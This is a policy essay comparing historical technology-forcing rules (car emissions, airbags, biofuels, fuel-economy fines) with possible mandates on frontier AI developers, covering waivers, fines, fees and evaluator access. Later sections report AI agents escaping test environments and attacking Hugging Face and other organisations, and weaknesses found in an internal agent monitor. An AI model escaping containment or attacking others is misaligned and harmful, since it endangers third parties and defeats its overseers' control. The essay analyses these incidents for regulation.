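A passive restraint protects people in a crash without requiring them to do anything. Regulators wanted one because only 25 to 30 per cent of motorists were known to wear seat belts. According to Lee and colleagues, the rule required the device to protect a 5-foot-9-inch dummy from specified injuries in frontal crashes at up to 30 miles per hour. The first deadline was July 1973 for front seats, and the other seats were to follow a year later.

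The road-safety agency had set these dates itself, so it could change them. It postponed the requirement several times and rescinded it in 1981. Carmakers planned to comply mainly with automatic seat belts that owners could detach, and the agency doubted that these would do much good. Insurance companies sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had acted unlawfully because it had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. The agency had to reconsider, and the government issued a new passive-restraint rule the following year.

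The legal test in *State Farm*, which the D.C. Circuit also applied to biofuels, requires "a rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency can weaken a rule and still meet this test if it has good reasons. The toxic-air proclamations would probably fail it, at least for coke plants, which helps explain why the government is arguing that courts may not examine them. But the Court did not rule on passive restraints until 1983, ten years after the first deadline, and its decision could not make up for the protection that passengers had already missed.

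### Why a mandate may need a waiver

Leaving waivers out of a mandate carries its own risks, despite the problems these cases show. The Supreme Court's decision in *Union Electric* suggests that a court is unlikely to strike down an Act of Congress merely because nobody can meet it. An agency's rule is more vulnerable, because the agency must explain why it expects the technology to arrive. Congress can also repeal either one. If the biofuel law had contained no waiver, refiners would have owed penalties in 2010 and 2011 for failing to buy a fuel that nobody made, which would have given them a strong argument for repeal. Members of Congress have introduced bills to repeal the programme even with its waivers, but it has run since 2006.

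Refusing temporary relief may also leave a regulator worse off. EPA denied International Harvester a one-year suspension, and the company went to court, which ruled that the 1975 limits did not cover its trucks at all. The judges might well have read the statute the same way if EPA had granted the suspension, but the question could have been less urgent. Their view that a safety valve makes a strict rule easier to enforce is plausible if relief is hard to get. It gives little support to the presidential exemptions, which covered entire industries on the basis of an email and a page of general statements.

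### Waivers for AI developers

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let a company apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver from federal rules that hold back an AI product. The waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total. The bill is aimed at existing regulations, none of which is a technology-forcing mandate on frontier developers. But if Congress enacted it and an agency later set such a mandate by regulation, developers might be able to apply for waivers from that mandate too. Ten years is longer than any delay Congress or EPA granted for the 1970 car limits, and a frontier developer would replace its models many times in that period.

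The bill would also place the scheme in the White House rather than in the agency responsible for each rule. A White House office can consider a rule's costs across the whole economy, which a specialised agency may overlook. But it is also closer to the president, and the toxic-air cases show that technical findings can carry little weight when he makes the decision.

Size thresholds could work like the definition of a light truck. A developer that stops training at 9 × 10^25 computing operations stays below the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 and the similar laws of New York and Illinois. It does not have to prove that compliance is impossible, and nobody reviews its case. Better training methods would make this exemption more valuable. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then after three years a developer could use an eighth as much computing to match a model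 that once needed 10^26 operations. Growing budgets bring more developers over the threshold, so a fixed threshold does not always weaken with time, but it stops matching the level of danger it was chosen to represent.

The heavier state duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it could also exempt a well-funded developer that has trained a very capable model and not yet sold much. The EU can partly close gaps in the definition by designating smaller models individually, but this gives officials more discretion, and developers will have reason to contest each decision.

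The biofuel case shows the risk of imposing a mandate on companies that cannot develop the required technology. Suppose a law told hospitals and banks to use only AI agents that stayed within their authorised scope in all but 1 in 10,000 runs. If no developer sold such an agent, the hospitals and banks, like the refiners, could neither comply nor do the research themselves, and a waiver would be almost unavoidable. The law should therefore put the duty on developers. A regulator that wanted to keep pressure on them would also need a statute that did not tie the permitted failure rate to the regulator's forecast of what they would achieve anyway.

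A frontier developer would find a national-security waiver the easiest form of relief to request. Its models may be useful to the armed forces, and it can argue that any restriction helps foreign competitors. Under wording like that of section 112(i)(4), the president could accept this argument, and the claim that the technology was unavailable, without giving reasons. He might also refuse. The same administration that excused the power plants in 2025 in effect held back Anthropic's models in June 2026, so developers could not count on his support, and each would have a reason to seek his favour.

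The national security argument for a waiver is weakest when the standard itself protects national security. If a developer can't stop a foreign state from stealing its model weights, excusing it from the security standard leaves the country more exposed, however useful the model may be. It might still be reasonable to let the armed forces use the model on a protected government network while the developer works to meet the standard. A waiver limited to that use would meet the military need without letting the developer sell an unprotected model to everyone else.

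## Penalties too large to impose and too small to matter

A firm that cannot get an extension or a waiver may still ignore a mandate if it does not fear the penalty. Firms doubt that a government will impose a penalty that would badly hurt the public. If a penalty costs less than compliance, they can pay it instead. The threat to close the car industry in the 1970s was too drastic to be credible, while American fuel-economy fines were small enough for some carmakers to pay year after year.

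### How EPA handled a threat it could not carry out

The Clean Air Act of 1970 banned the sale of new cars that EPA had not certified and set a fine of up to $10,000 for each one. On ten million cars, the fines could have come to $100 billion. Judge Leventhal remarked that EPA would never use its power to shut down the industry, given how much depended on cars. According to his opinion, about 28 per cent of workers outside farming earned their living from the industry and its products. Senator Griffin had called the approach a "dangerous game of economic roulette".

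Ruckelshaus tried to make companies fear the agency anyway. Daniels, Follett and Davis report in *The Making of the Clean Air Act* that he wanted the agency to be a "gorilla in the closet", a frightening power held in reserve. They consider his refusal to suspend the 1975 limits his most outstanding decision, because it proved that the law could affect industry. Their judgment seems generous, since he granted the suspension eleven months later.

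Critics in the Senate were harsher. A memorandum that Daniels and colleagues found in the files called the refusal a "superficially tough stance" and alleged that manufacturers had knowingly given false information without serious consequences. If that was true, EPA had failed to use a penalty it could have imposed without closing a factory. Consistently punishing companies for false data would also have given carmakers more reason to take the larger threat seriously.

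Ruckelshaus faced a similar problem in Los Angeles, where a judge threatened to jail him for contempt unless EPA imposed traffic controls strict enough to meet the air-quality deadline. He announced a plan to take 80 per cent of the city's cars off the road, and a reporter asked whether it was a joke. Ruckelshaus later recalled being convinced that the announcement would bring relief from the requirement, and it did. He had been open about what the law demanded, but companies could also conclude from the episode that an absurd requirement would not last.

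Russell Train took over in 1973, as fuel shortages were making environmental rules less popular. When the White House proposed thirteen amendments to weaken the Act in early 1974, he told the press he would fight most of them, and the version that reached Congress was milder. His suspension of the 1977 car limits angered environmentalists, but Daniels and colleagues defend it because Train kept the industry committed to the catalytic converter, while Congress took responsibility for moving the main deadlines.

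Their defence is reasonable, but it suggests that the shutdown power contributed little to enforcement by then. EPA could enforce the interim standards because most of the industry could meet them. Refusing to certify the few models that failed would have hurt their manufacturers without leaving the country short of cars.

### Fines that carmakers could afford

Under the fuel-economy law of 1975, a carmaker whose fleet missed the required average owed a set amount for every car in the fleet, for each tenth of a mile per gallon of shortfall. The rate began at $5, then rose to $5.50 and stayed there for about two decades. At $5.50, a company that fell short by 2 miles per gallon owed $110 a car, or $11 million on 100,000 cars. The $110 was less than 0.2 per cent of the price of a $60,000 luxury car.

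BMW, Mercedes-Benz and other European makers of powerful cars regularly paid fines. American carmakers avoided them for many years, partly because they regarded a shortfall as a breach of the law that might lead shareholders to sue, but General Motors and the owner of Chrysler eventually paid fines too. A small fine can therefore work on a firm that cares about obeying the law, though the effect may not last.

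Inflation had removed about three-quarters of the original fine's value by 2018. The government raised the rate to $14 for 2019 models after a long dispute, but in July 2025 Congress cut it to zero. The standards stayed in force, so a carmaker could miss them by any margin and owe nothing. The change also hurt companies that had beaten the standard and earned credits to sell, because carmakers that missed it no longer needed credits to avoid a fine.

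Congress made the cut in a budget law, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority. A fine raises revenue, so it fits into such a law more easily than a technical standard does. Legislators who want to weaken a mandate may therefore find it easier to remove the penalty than to repeal the duty.

### A fee that cancels the gain

In 1977 Congress created an intermediate option for heavy trucks and their engines: the nonconformance penalty, a fee for selling an engine that misses the standard. The fee must be high enough that manufacturers that comply are not at a competitive disadvantage. To set it, EPA estimates the cost of compliance per engine, including any extra fuel and maintenance the owner pays for. The fee rises with the engine's emissions, and an engine above an emissions ceiling cannot be sold. The statute also requires EPA to raise the fee periodically, so that a company that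 can afford it at first has a growing reason to fix its engine.

EPA offered this option in 2012 to Navistar, an American truck maker. Trucks could emit at most 0.20 grams of nitrogen oxides per brake horsepower-hour, a unit of engine work. Navistar's competitors treated the exhaust with a urea solution, but Navistar had tried and failed to meet the limit by changing the engine itself. It had kept selling by using emission credits from earlier years, and these were running out. In January EPA issued an emergency rule that let manufacturers sell engines emitting up to 0.50 grams for a fee of at most $1,919 per engine.

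Navistar's competitors, which had paid for the urea systems, sued, arguing that the fee was too low to offset Navistar's savings. In June 2012 the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down in *Mack Trucks v. EPA* because EPA had skipped public comment without an adequate reason, since the only emergency was Navistar's shortage of credits. In July Navistar announced that it would adopt the urea technology after all. EPA's final rule in September nearly doubled the maximum fee for the largest engines, to $3,775, which suggests that the competitors had been right that the original fee was too low. The same court struck down the final rule in 2013, again over public comment.

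Navistar changed course after the court had removed the fee and while its credits were running out, so its decision does not show that a fee alone would have changed its plans. The episode does show why a regulator should settle how to calculate a fee before any firm needs it. EPA had to estimate the fee in a hurry, for a single known beneficiary, and the companies that had complied had good reason to attack it. Those companies were also useful to EPA, because they knew what compliance cost and wanted the fee to reflect it.

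A fee for AI developers could follow the same design. Suppose a mandate set a standard of at most 1 run in 10,000 in which an agent leaves its authorised scope, with a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, and that the necessary safeguards cost a developer 5 per cent of its revenue. A developer at the ceiling would pay 5 per cent of revenue, and one halfway between the standard and the ceiling would pay 2.5 per cent. Both fees would increase each year. Such a charge can make investing worthwhile even for a firm that expects its rivals to get more time, as in the invented example of three developers.

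The ceiling would be the hardest part to set. Paying a fee does not make an agent safer, so the ceiling has to exclude any agent that would be too dangerous to sell no matter how large a fee the developer pays. For security against the theft of model weights, there may be no acceptable range below the standard, because a developer cannot recover weights once a foreign state has copied them.

### What the AI laws can charge

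American state laws set low maximum fines for frontier developers. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act originally allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but amendments in March 2026 cut these to $1 million and $3 million. The state attorney general enforces the law in California, New York and Illinois.

The EU can impose far larger fines. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The table compares the maximum fines with the income of a developer that earns $47 billion a year.

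| Law | Maximum fine | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act as first signed | $10 million, then $30 million | 1.9 hours, then 5.6 hours |
| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million, then $3 million | 11 minutes, then 34 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of turnover, about $1.4 billion | 11 days |

A hundred maximum fines under SB 53, at $1 million each, would total less than one day of this developer's revenue. According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law before it passed. But there is a reasonable case for a low fine. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy. Writing and publishing a safety framework costs a large developer little, so a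 fine of that size may be enough to make it do so.

The defence is weaker when an honest report would cost the developer far more than the fine. If a truthful report on a new model would delay its release, a developer of this size could lose tens of millions of dollars a day, and a $1 million fine for a misleading report would hardly affect its decision. A mandate that required new technology would widen the gap. If compliance cost $2 billion, as in the invented example, the state would have to prove 2,000 separate violations before the fines matched that cost.

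Even the EU's maximum may be too low for a technology-forcing mandate. If safeguards cost 5 per cent of revenue every year, a company would still save money by skipping them and paying a single fine of 3 per cent. The fine is also based on the previous year's turnover, which favours fast-growing companies. If revenue has tripled since then, a 3 per cent fine amounts to 1 per cent of current revenue.

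### California goes to court under older laws

California has already sued a frontier developer over its safety practices, but mainly under laws that long predate SB 53. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16.

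The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during testing, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. OpenAI replied that the state appeared to be singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

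The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A developer earning $47 billion a year makes that in less than two seconds. The total penalty, however, depends on how the court counts violations. Four hundred violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. If the court counted a million misled users separately, the penalty could reach $2.5 billion.

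The older laws may also be attractive because they let a judge order a company to change what it does. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models, secure its test environments and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. Such an order could demand more than SB 53, which mostly holds a developer to its own framework. But it would bind only OpenAI, and would not directly require any change from Anthropic, which has disclosed that its models attacked three organisations during testing.

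California depends on AI companies somewhat as the country depended on carmakers in 1973. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The investment helped turn a state budget deficit into a projected surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, but he asked for money and safer testing, which the state could enforce without closing the company.

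A lawsuit of this size also takes staff. The complaint lists eight state lawyers under Bonta, and California would need many more to bring a similar case against each developer that missed a standard. Other states are busy with different complaints about OpenAI. At least eight had already sued it over dangerous medical advice, harm to children and other harm they attribute to ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press.

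### Europe starts with questions

The EU moved quickly but had not got far by December 2026. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use formal powers if these fail. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office nevertheless sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, had found the office very cooperative until then.

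Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One asked about model security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues. Publishing a summary requires no new technology, yet these companies had still not done it a year after the duty began. This suggests that some providers do not take even an easy duty seriously until someone can fine them.

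In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

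The companies may have a good legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argued that the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If neither argument succeeds, the size of the maximum fine will not matter in these cases.

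Staffing is another constraint. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. He compares the office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team was larger and had experience from competition cases. It opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

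Christoph thinks early proceedings can change companies' behaviour before any fine, because platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once the Commission began asking questions. This is plausible for duties a company can meet by hiring lawyers and engineers for a few months. But a developer deciding whether to spend billions on a new safeguard would want to know whether the Commission is willing to finish a case.

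The Commission can also settle a case by accepting a provider's offer of commitments to reduce a systemic risk and making them binding. This could produce better safeguards sooner than years of litigation over a fine. But if a mandate set a numerical limit, a developer might use a settlement to negotiate a weaker one for itself, so the commitments would need a deadline for meeting the original limit.

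### Withdrawing one model

The EU's strongest sanction is an order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could be much worse for a developer than a fine. If one model brought in half of the $47 billion, a worldwide withdrawal would cost about $450 million a week, and the loss would exceed the maximum fine after little more than three weeks. An order covering only the EU would cost less, depending on how much the developer sells there.

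An order to withdraw one model is more believable than an order to close an industry, because customers can often use something else. A hospital that loses access to a model may be able to switch to a competitor's, or to the same developer's previous model, which the developer can run on the same computers the next day. A carmaker that could not certify its 1975 cars could not go back to building the previous year's, because the stricter limits applied to everything it built that year. The public would therefore lose much less than the developer from a withdrawal, whereas in 1973 a shutdown would have badly hurt both the public and the carmakers.

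The American government did something similar in June 2026, when it in effect held back new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Few customers depended on those models yet. A regulator will find it easier to block a model before release than to remove one that hospitals already rely on, so a mandate should require tests early enough for the regulator to act before release.

The threat to withdraw a model becomes less believable if every developer misses the standard, because the regulator would then have to withdraw all of their models. It would face much the same choice as EPA. Older models could serve as a fallback only if the mandate let developers keep selling them. A rule that applied only to new models would allow this, but it would also let developers keep earning money from models that miss the standard.

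Foreign governments may also object. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms. European officials might therefore hesitate to order an American model off the market, even if European customers could easily replace it. An American regulator would not face that pressure, but it would have to answer to politicians who worry about losing ground to foreign competitors.

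Withdrawal works poorly when a developer has published its model weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model. It also would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because at least one of the models involved had not been released. To address risks that arise during testing, a regulator would need the power to halt particular experiments or require a secure environment before they resume. A developer could keep selling its existing models during such a halt, so the regulator could impose it without cutting off the public's access to them.

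## Regulators' dependence on firms for technical information

A regulator needs to know what the technology can do before it can sensibly refuse an extension, limit a waiver or set a nonconformance penalty. The firms it regulates usually know more, and they may benefit from being pessimistic about what is feasible. EPA's 1972 judgment on the car emission limits shows how much control firms have over a feasibility finding, even when they hide nothing.

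### How EPA reached its finding in 1972

The Clean Air Act gave EPA 60 days to decide on an application for a suspension. As Leventhal describes the process, the agency began with results from 500 test vehicles, 384 run by carmakers and 116 by makers of catalysts and other exhaust devices. EPA narrowed these down to cars with the system it considered most effective, a noble-metal catalyst combined with engine changes. It adjusted their readings to match the conditions it expected in 1975 and projected their emissions to 50,000 miles. EPA should then have worked out whether the companies could build enough complying cars to meet basic demand, but it made no finding on whether they could retool in time.

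The carmakers shaped the evidence EPA received by choosing which test cars to build, what fuel to burn and how far to drive them. Ruckelshaus complained that they had often failed to describe the car or its fuel, had adjusted parts without explaining why, and had seldom repeated a test that gave an odd result. Only a few cars had run 20,000 miles, and none had run the required 50,000. The only car that met both limits, a Chrysler, did so only because EPA disregarded some high readings that it blamed on engine faults.

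General Motors had done little testing of noble-metal catalysts, so EPA had to forecast how a hypothetical GM car would perform. A company can therefore make a standard look less feasible by not testing the most promising technology.

EPA's own adjustments then gave the companies plenty to attack.

| What EPA allowed for | Effect on predicted emissions | The judges' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol, which damages catalysts | Usually raised them | Oil companies disagreed about how little lead they could deliver |
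| Some test cars controlled nitrogen oxides more than the 1975 rules required | Lowered them | None |
| Wear between 4,000 and 50,000 miles | Raised or lowered them, depending on the car | EPA did not explain why Ford's cars would get cleaner, and left out some of Chrysler's readings |
| Differences between prototypes and production cars | Raised them | EPA had not shown that results from closely controlled experimental cars would apply to other models |
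| One replacement of the catalyst | Lowered them | No carmaker had tested this, yet the forecast for GM depended on it |
| Regular maintenance | Kept them close to test results | Ordinary drivers might not pay for it |

The Chrysler that met the limits shows how much could depend on these assumptions. EPA estimated that, with the amount of lead it expected in 1975 petrol, the car would emit 1.51 grams of carbon monoxide per mile after 4,000 miles. It multiplied this by 1.5 for wear, which gives about 2.3 grams at 50,000 miles, under the limit of 3.4. With the maximum lead EPA would permit, the result was about 2.7 grams. EPA gave no margin of error for its predictions, but the National Academy of Sciences thought manufacturers' data could be wrong by 20 to 30 per cent. An error of 30 per cent would raise the 2.7 grams to about 3.6, over the limit.

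EPA also argued that the companies had not submitted enough evidence for their case. The judges replied that the companies had produced all the data there was and EPA had not specifically asked for more. This reasoning is a problem for regulators, because a firm that has done little testing has little data to hand over. The Act required "all good faith efforts," so EPA could have refused relief to a company that had not seriously tried, but Ruckelshaus expressly declined to rule on good faith in 1972.

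Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed that EPA should reconsider but doubted that judges should be assessing its methods. He admitted that he did not know enough to tell whether its calculations were statistically valid. He would have made EPA let opposing experts question its methods before it decided, even if this took another 30 days. His approach would probably have worked better, since the companies could criticise most of the calculations only after the decision, when EPA had a position to defend.

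### What EPA learned from other sources

EPA could compel companies to supply evidence. In 1972 it subpoenaed eight vehicle manufacturers that had not applied for a suspension, as well as the makers of catalysts and reactors. For the second round of hearings in 1973, Chrysler gave the agency six volumes of documents at its request, including minutes of the company's internal committee on emissions policy. Ruckelshaus's second decision, which the Senate Committee on Public Works reprinted, shows what the agency could do with better evidence.

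Carmakers had warned that many catalysts would fail on the road. They claimed failure rates of 10 to 20 per cent in testing, and Chrysler reported up to 40 per cent. EPA found two problems that it could not have discovered from the failure rates alone. First, the carmakers often counted any physical damage as a failure. EPA compared five melted or cracked catalysts from a Ford test with fourteen undamaged ones and found no statistically significant difference in how well they worked. One badly melted Chrysler catalyst still removed 70 per cent of the hydrocarbons and 90 per cent of the carbon monoxide. Second, Chrysler had designed its test driving to overstress parts, which failed about ten times as often as in ordinary use.

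Catalyst suppliers stood to gain if EPA kept the limits, but Ruckelshaus thought most carmakers did not work closely with them, and a supplier in that position may not know how well its device will work in a finished car. Suppliers also could not say much about assembly lines. Two shared the carmakers' fears about mass production. Four others were more optimistic about their own factories, but none denied that the process as a whole might run into trouble. GM's witnesses openly put the most emphasis on problems they could not yet identify. A regulator can't check a warning like that against test data, and the risk of production failures was the deciding reason for the suspension.

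Foreign carmakers supplied proof that the limits were physically possible to meet. Honda and Toyo Kogyo, which made Mazdas, planned to sell cars with new kinds of engine that needed no catalyst and could pollute even less than conventional cars with one. Ruckelshaus accepted that such engines could meet the 1975 limits. But the American companies could not switch to them in time, so the proof did not show whether those companies could supply the market with compliant cars in 1975.

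The National Academy gave EPA an independent judgment, though one based partly on manufacturers' data. Its advantage was a larger sample, from which it drew more cautious conclusions. It used 55 vehicles to recommend an interim standard, while EPA's forecast that all three big carmakers could comply depended on one Ford, one Chrysler and the hypothetical GM car.

### The 1969 suit and the "information vacuum"

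EPA had particular reason to distrust a united industry. The carmakers that the Justice Department sued in 1969 had shared emission-control patents and research under a 1955 agreement. The Senate committee reprinted a confidential department memorandum setting out the evidence against them, but no court ever tested that evidence.

The memorandum suggests that the carmakers misled California in 1964 about their timetable for meeting the state's exhaust standard. In March of that year they publicly set their 1967 models as the target. According to an internal document that the memorandum attributes to Ford, the company was preparing to comply with its 1966 models but recommended that "the 1967 goal remain our public posture". Chrysler was supplying about 1,000 cars with its own exhaust system to Los Angeles County, which had decided to buy Chryslers wherever possible. Ford's president, Arjay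 Miller, complained in a handwritten note that Chrysler was "playing us as suckers". Justice Department staff believed that the other companies then persuaded Chrysler to join the plan for delay.

The staff did not believe every accusation. They found too little evidence that carmakers had agreed to boycott independent inventors' devices, and thought the industry's own systems compared well with those devices. They also investigated a claim that GM had bought more valves from a supplier, TRW, in return for TRW working slowly on pollution control, but rising car sales could explain the extra valves.

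The consent decree of October 1969 banned carmakers from exchanging unpublished applied research on emission controls and from agreeing on when to install them. They also had to license their existing shared patents, generally without royalties, to anyone who asked. Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that the ban on sharing research created an "information vacuum" in which nobody knew how far the technology had advanced. In his account, EPA filled it through technical assessments and hearings between 1972 and 1975, producing knowledge that carmakers, suppliers and consumer advocates could also use.

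The 1973 decision supports Vinsel's account, since EPA could compare results that the companies could not compare privately. But "vacuum" may be slightly too strong, because the decree still let carmakers exchange basic research, testing methods and some results from advanced prototypes. The two timetables of 1964 also suggest that regulators did not have full access to the industry's shared knowledge before 1969.

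Another part of the decree may have helped EPA more directly. It barred carmakers from filing joint statements about whether they could meet a standard or its deadline, unless the regulator authorised it in writing. Each company therefore had to give its own account, and the accounts differed. In 1972 Ford proposed interim limits for 1975 of about half the 1974 levels. By 1973 both Ford and GM were less pessimistic about catalysts than Chrysler.

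A mandate on frontier developers could copy this rule without restricting research. If one developer finds a way to keep agents within their authorised scope, the public will usually want the others to learn it. There is much less reason to let developers agree on what to tell a regulator about whether a deadline is realistic.

### When a firm gains by breaking ranks

Puller's model helps explain when a firm would want to give a more optimistic answer than its rivals. The regulator in the model sees every firm's progress, so a firm can get a weaker standard only by making less progress. A real firm may also make progress and conceal it.

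For two firms that sell the same product and compete by choosing how much to produce, with demand falling in a straight line as the price rises, Puller gives each firm's profit before research costs as:

(a − 2c + r)² / 9b

Here c is the firm's own cost per unit, r is its rival's, and a and b describe demand. A stricter standard raises both costs, so the firm gains only if its rival's cost rises by more than twice as much as its own.

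Suppose a is 10, b is 1 and each firm's cost is 4, so each earns a profit of 4. If a stricter standard adds 0.5 to the leader's cost and 2 to its rival's, the leader's profit rises to about 5.4 and the rival's falls to about 0.7, so the leader benefits from telling the regulator that the standard is feasible. But if the rival can copy the leader's technology, so that both costs rise by only 0.5, the leader's profit falls to about 3.4 and it would do better to keep quiet.

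A firm is therefore most likely to break with the rest of its industry when its rivals cannot easily copy its technology and it expects the regulator to tighten the rule. DuPont may have been in this position with its alternatives to CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. It planned to stop making CFCs ahead of schedule, and Puller reports that some analysts thought the company hoped to speed up regulation and hurt rivals that lacked good alternatives.

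A company that disagrees with the rest of its industry also has a stake in what regulators decide. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of American health and safety standards, shows that companies sometimes seek stricter rules for their own products and get them by choosing which scientific information to give regulators. A developer with an unusually good safeguard might exaggerate the danger of selling a model without it, or propose a test that suits its own design.

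Copying would also be a problem for AI. If others can reproduce a safeguard from a research paper, its inventor has little lasting advantage and gains less from a rule requiring it. The Clean Air Act let the government ask a court to make a patent holder license essential pollution-control technology on reasonable terms, though EPA had not used this power by the 1973 ruling. Compulsory licensing would spread an AI safeguard faster, but unless the payment were generous, it would weaken a developer's reason to reveal that the safeguard worked.

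### Who sees unreleased models

A regulator considering a cap on how often agents leave their authorised scope would want to know the lowest rate any developer had achieved. Testing released products would not be enough, because a developer might have achieved that rate with an unreleased model or with monitoring software it uses only internally.

A regulator deciding whether a standard is feasible has to worry that developers may hide good results, as well as the bad ones that usually concern safety evaluators. For example, a developer whose internal agent leaves its scope once in 20,000 runs has little reason to disclose this while the regulator is deciding whether a rate of 1 in 10,000 is achievable.

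Government testers have depended largely on developers' cooperation. The US AI Safety Institute, since succeeded by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), chose a private company, Scale AI, as its first independent evaluator. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes voluntary tests, with developers choosing whether to share the results with the institute. The executive order of June 2026 also left access before release voluntary. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* had earlier called for a federal law that would formally authorise CAISI and perhaps create a testing regime, in exchange for narrow pre-emption of state rules on frontier safety. Britain's AI Security Institute has likewise worked with developers by agreement. Voluntary access can reveal a great deal about risk, but a developer could decline a test that would show a stricter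 standard is feasible.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has probably had some of the widest access of any outside group. But according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023 and then seemed to have no special access for some time.

By 2026 METR had much more access to companies' models. METR's *Updates*, a list of its work, includes pre-deployment evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For a report published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over its public report.

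Other METR reviews depend more heavily on what the developer supplies. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models automating research and development. According to the review, the evidence included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. For a review in 2025, METR had also interviewed key employees. METR tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on non-public evidence, but outsiders cannot check that evidence.

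This kind of review can expose a weak argument, much as EPA exposed a loose definition of catalyst failure. It is less likely to uncover something the company has not recorded. If OpenAI learned of its agents' attack only from Hugging Face, as California alleges, a regulator who questioned the company before then would not have learned of the attack, even if the company had answered honestly.

### Embedded evaluators

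In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. The first of these evaluators were in place at Anthropic by mid-October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

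OpenAI was slower, and in October it was still "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Later that month METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. Their access was substantial, but it covered only one system for a limited time.

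Anthropic's scheme has three tiers.

| Tier | Evaluator in October 2026 | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | A narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None named | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

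The third tier gives METR considerable independence. Anthropic cannot veto its findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. But customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details remain off limits. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

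These terms leave it unclear what METR could disclose about feasibility. METR is allowed to publish findings about Anthropic's practices, which would seem to cover a safeguard that the company has built but not used. But a working safeguard could also be a trade secret, and Anthropic might argue that its details fall within a category the company is allowed to redact.

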